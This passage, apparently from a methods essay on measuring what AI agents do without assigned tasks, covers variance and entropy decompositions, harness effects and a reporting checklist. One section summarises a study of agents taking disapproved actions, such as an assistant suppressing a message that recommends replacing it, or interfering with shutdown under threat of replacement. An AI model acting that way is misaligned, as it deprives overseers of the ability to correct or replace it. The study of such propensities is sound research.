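*Read and Ignore* doesn't report variance shares. The table gives them as percentages of the sum of squares, calculated here from the paper's production rates for ten models in the sandbox and with records.

| Source of variation | All ten models | Without Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 97 | 86 |
| Environment | 0.2 | 2 |
| Interaction | 3 | 12 |

The model's share is so high largely because of Apertus. It was productive in an average of 94 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent across all ten models, and this gap accounts for about 70 per cent of the total sum of squares. Excluding Apertus makes the interaction's share four times as large, even though the results for the other nine models are unchanged.

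The calculation can't fully separate the interaction from noise, because it uses one rate for each model in each environment. If the runs were independent, noise would account for only about 8 per cent of the interaction among the ten models. The rest could reflect real differences in how the models responded to the records, or changes between the two sets of runs.

The split also depends on the scale. When the rates are expressed as log odds instead of percentages, with half a run added to each count so that the log odds are defined for rates of zero, the model accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation, the environment for 2 per cent and their interaction for 8 per cent.

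A variance share depends on the models and environments in the experiment, so none of these figures is a general measure of how much models matter. Anything that stays the same throughout the experiment contributes nothing to the share. If all the plants in a greenhouse get the same light, light explains none of the differences in their height, even though they couldn't grow without it. Both kinds of workspace had the same harness, actions and prompts, which could have strongly influenced every run without adding to the environment's share.

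The setup's share of the variation would have been much larger if the calculation had treated the task as part of the setup. Adding records raised average production by less than 3 points, whereas giving agents with records an explicit task raised it by 67.

An experimenter must therefore decide which setups the result should apply to. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, calls the choice of which prompts count as admissible "a substantive decision, not a technical one". Someone who tests only folders on a computer has likewise decided not to ask about canvases or musical keyboards.

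### Measuring uncertainty about a choice

Sums of squares suit a single rate, such as how often agents program. They are awkward when an agent can program, write, draw or stop, because these categories have no numerical order. Entropy measures how uncertain the choice is without needing one:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of runs in which the agent chooses activity c. Entropy is 0 if every run ends in the same activity, 1 bit if two activities are equally common, and 3 bits if eight are. If E is the environment and M is the model, then

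H(C) = I(C;E) + I(C;M|E) + H(C|E,M)

- I(C;E) is the average reduction in uncertainty from learning which environment the agent was in.
- I(C;M|E) is the further reduction from also learning which model it was.
- H(C|E,M) is the uncertainty that remains, because the same model in the same environment doesn't always make the same choice.

This identity is exact, and it doesn't assume that the effects of model and environment add up.

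In the example above, with equal numbers of runs in each combination, agents program in 60 per cent of all runs, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing the environment reduces this to an average of 0.68 bits, and knowing the model as well reduces it to 0.60. The environment therefore accounts for about 30 per cent of the uncertainty, the model for 8 per cent and noise for 62 per cent.

The split between model and environment depends on which is counted first. If the model comes first, it accounts for 3 per cent of the variation and the environment for 35 per cent. Noise accounts for the other 62 per cent in either order. The models differ only in the studio, so knowing the model explains more of the variation once the environment is known. Averaging the two orders gives about 33 per cent for the environment and 5 per cent for the model. Adding harness and prompt makes 24 possible orders,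 so researchers should state which order they used or average over all of them.

Small samples make the model look more important than it is. Suppose ten models choose among eight activities, with 15 runs per model in each environment. Even if the models were identical, knowing which one was running would appear to reduce uncertainty about the activity by roughly 0.3 bits out of a possible 3, because of chance differences between runs. To correct for this, the experimenter can shuffle the model labels within each environment many times and subtract the average reduction from the measured one.

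### Strong situations

In the example, learning which model is running reduces the uncertainty in the studio by 17 per cent but makes no difference in the terminal. The psychologist Walter Mischel described a similar contrast in people. In a strong situation, such as a red traffic light, nearly everyone understands what to do and does the same thing. In a weak situation, such as a free afternoon, behaviour depends more on the person.

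A terminal with an empty project folder may be a strong situation for agents. An experimenter who tested models A and B only there would find no difference between them and might conclude that they had the same preferences, even though one programs five times as often as the other in the studio.

The logit model used earlier shows how a setup that strongly favours one activity can hide a difference between models. Suppose one model programs in 50 per cent of runs and another in 10 per cent. If a setup adds 6 to the utility of programming for both, the rates become 99.8 and 97.8 per cent. The difference between the models' own utilities is the same, but the gap between their rates has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 2.

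Whether a situation is strong also depends on how finely the observer sorts the outcomes. Ou's agents all programmed, so the setup looks strong if the observer records only whether they programmed. It looks weaker if the observer also records what they built, since Claude built the Game of Life and Codex built a to-do app.

To compare models, an experimenter should therefore use at least one environment where the share of runs ending in the activity of interest is well away from 0% and 100%. If the question is what agents will do in an ordinary coding product, though, the strong situation is the relevant one to test.

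### Varying twelve factors at once

Two environments usually differ in many ways, so finding that the environment explains a large share of the variation doesn't identify which feature is responsible. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, presents a method for measuring the effects of many features together. It studies when agents take actions that people would disapprove of. In one environment, an assistant that selected important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. These agents had assigned tasks, but the same method would work for task-free runs.

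The researchers varied 12 factors, including whether the agent's goal conflicted with the company's, whether the agent faced replacement, how much irrelevant material it saw, and the date. For each run, they chose the value of each factor independently at random. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments, though a few factors didn't fit every environment.

Testing every combination of values would have taken about 7.4 million runs for one model in one environment. The researchers drew values at random instead, which required far fewer runs because each run provides evidence about every factor that varies in its environment.

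#### Odds ratios

Järviniemi and colleagues analysed the results with a logistic regression:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

P is the probability of the behaviour, and P / (1 − P) is its odds. Each model has its own baseline b in each environment, and each c is the amount that a factor's value adds to the log-odds. Utilities in the earlier examples use the same scale, so adding 2 to the utility of programming multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4.

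An odds ratio compares the odds of a behaviour under two values of a factor. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 50 to 54 per cent are both 4 points, but their odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. The first ratio is larger because the behaviour became about five times as common, while in the second case it became only slightly more common.

The formula assumes that the factors' effects add up on this scale. If a threat of replacement mattered only when the agent thought nobody was watching, the formula would spread that effect over all the runs. Detecting that the effect depends on oversight would require an extra term for the combination of threat and oversight.

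#### Changes and absolute rates

Järviniemi and colleagues focused on changes in a behavior's rate because an absolute rate usually has several explanations. If a model rarely interferes with a process that will shut it down, it may care little about being shut down, or it may avoid interfering with anything people have arranged. Changing only whether the process threatens the model helps to separate these explanations.

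Changing only the terminal would likewise help to show whether programming is a setup's default.

#### Tuning an environment until a behaviour appears

Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to study a rare behaviour. Their early environments typically produced no cases of it, so they revised the environments until it appeared. This can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers select an environment because it produced a result and then treat that result as evidence.

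Suppose an agent programs in half of its runs, whatever its environment, and an experimenter tries 20 versions of the environment with ten runs each. The chance that the agent will program in eight or more of the ten runs for at least one version is about two in three. If the experimenter picks that version, removes a folder of code and runs it again, the rate of programming will probably fall back towards 50 per cent, and the folder will seem to have caused the high rate.

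To reduce this problem, the researchers tested their revisions on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factors, instead of the combination they expected to work best. An experimenter can also discard the runs used for tuning and collect new ones with and without the folder. Neither precaution makes a tuned environment typical of ordinary use, as the researchers acknowledge.

#### The main result

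Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they affected whether the behaviour would serve the agent's goals. The other six, such as the date and general instructions about how to reason, were not. The two groups explained the behaviour about equally well, and the researchers found no clear trend in the strategic share as models became more capable. They calculated each group's share by averaging its contribution when added before the other group and when added after it, which avoids the dependence on order described above.

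The share could still change if the factors were different. Subtle versions of a strategic factor would make strategy look less important. The researchers note that their cues about whether an action would work were often subtler than their cues about threats and conflicts.

### The same model in another harness

Much of the evidence on how harnesses affect agents comes from benchmarks, which score agents on assigned tasks. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested every combination of five models, five harnesses and three seeds on 107 medical tasks. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in scores, the harness for 12 per cent, their interaction for 12 per cent and differences between seeds for 18 per cent.

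Each factor's share of the variation depended on the kind of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40 per cent. When agents worked through large sets of clinical data, where success was rare, differences between seeds accounted for 40 per cent and the model for 36.

Many of the differences between harnesses came from whether the agent delivered an answer. In eight of ten comparisons on calculation and patient-history tasks, scores on the questions that agents answered in every harness differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. Similarly, a harness could change how often an agent with no task leaves a finished essay without changing how often it starts one.

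#### One unusual model

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

The variance shares, calculated here from the published averages, depend heavily on Qwen. With all ten models included, the model accounts for about 51 per cent of the variance, the harness for 11 per cent and the interaction between them for 38 per cent. Without Qwen, the shares are 71, 11 and 17 per cent. The model's share rises because Qwen's low scores were mostly confined to two harnesses. Removing Apertus from the earlier calculation had the opposite effect. The interaction share also includes noise, since each model attempted each task only once per harness.

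#### A rerun as the yardstick

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the noise directly by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three harnesses on 45 difficult software tasks. Repeating a run changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, and switching the harness also changed 13 per cent. Switching the model changed 26 per cent. The harness therefore had little effect beyond the noise on which tasks succeeded.

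There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above one of them on the 45 difficult tasks. An experimenter who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode's effect on the other.

#### Whether the harness can matter more than the model

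*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often affects performance more than the choice among comparable leading models. In one of its examples, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same harness, while one model's score differed by 9.5 points between two harnesses.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, seem to find the opposite. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two harnesses. After adjusting for the benchmarks' difficulty, the range of effects across models was 5.2 times the range across harnesses.

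Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. Shi and colleagues included small, cheap models as well as leading ones, which widens the range between models. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, which narrows it. The choice of models also changed the result in the medical experiment. Across all five models, changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness on every kind of task. But among the three models in the main results, the harness mattered more for finding facts in patient histories.

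Zhang and colleagues' examples from public leaderboards are weaker evidence than a factorial experiment, because different groups chose and tuned the harnesses. Some large effects also appear in more controlled comparisons. Engländer and colleagues found that one model solved 46.9 per cent of software tasks in one harness and 25.2 per cent in another, though it had only a command shell in each. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three harnesses on questions that require searching the web and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions differed by 28 points between harnesses when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs were included. One harness also had different tools, which could explain part of the gap.

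#### Opposite effects that cancel out

An average effect can be small even when the effects on individual models are large, as happened when agents received records in *Read and Ignore*. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three harnesses. The harness explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. Yet a harness that split questions into parts worsened Claude Opus 4.6's score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 16.8 points and improved Llama 4's by 18.8.

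Such interactions can also change which model comes first. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. Likewise, a claim that one model programs more than another may hold only in the harness used to compare them.

Benchmark scores are indirect evidence about task-free runs. An assigned task tells the agent what to do, so the harness mainly affects how well the agent does it. Without a task, the harness's instructions and tools may have more influence on what the agent chooses to do. The clarification rates that Huang and colleagues measured give some support for this, though most of that support comes from one harness.

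### Repeats and rewordings

Even a benchmark with hundreds of tasks gives different scores when it is repeated. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six combinations of model and harness on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and the agents then followed different strategies.

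According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same experiment suggests that researchers need about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point one, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

A task-free run may produce only one main choice, so it carries much less information than a run through 500 tasks. But repeating the same prompt many times isn't enough either. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out, consistent results across such repeats generalise only to that prompt and model. If an experimenter uses k wordings with n runs of each, the standard error of the average rate is

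√(σ_w² / k + σ_r² / (kn))

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_r is the standard deviation between runs with the same wording.

Suppose the standard deviation between wordings (σ_w) is 20 points and the standard deviation between runs of the same wording (σ_r) is 50 points, the value for an even choice between two activities. Running one wording 100 times gives a standard error of 21 points. Dividing the same 100 runs equally among ten wordings reduces it to 8 points.

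A value of 20 for σ_w is realistic for at least one model. In *Read and Ignore*, the share of runs in which Llama 3.1 8B was productive had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points across four reworded prompts. The share was 95 per cent with "Do whatever you would like to do." and 42.5 per cent with "No task has been assigned to you." Some of this variation may reflect a real difference in meaning, because the first prompt invites the agent to act and the second only describes its situation.

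### A reporting checklist

1. Cross the factors. Run every model in every environment and harness, with equal numbers of runs where possible. If a company's harness works only with its own models, add a plain harness that works with all of them. Report the interactions as well as the averages, and count how often two models change places, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

2. Reword the prompts. Write several versions before seeing any results, give the rate for each, and treat differences between them as part of the uncertainty. Keep invitations to act separate from neutral statements that there is no task.

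3. Repeat the runs. Start each one with a fresh context and clean files, and mix the conditions over the same period. Report every difference between setups next to the difference between identical reruns, as Liu and Han recommend for harnesses.

4. Fix the outcome categories in advance. Decide whether a program that draws a picture counts as programming or drawing, and how to record questions, loops and inactivity. Gringras found that sorting answers by keywords instead of using a language model as a judge would have changed four of five exploratory findings. Publishing the plan before the experiment, and listing any later departures from it as Starace did, lets readers check that the categories didn't change to fit the results.

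5. Publish the setup. Include the model and harness versions, all the prompts, the tool descriptions in their original order, the starting files, the temperature, the limits on length and time, and the full record of each run. Minor settings can matter. Liu and Han traced much of OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B to responses that reached a length limit, because OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed.
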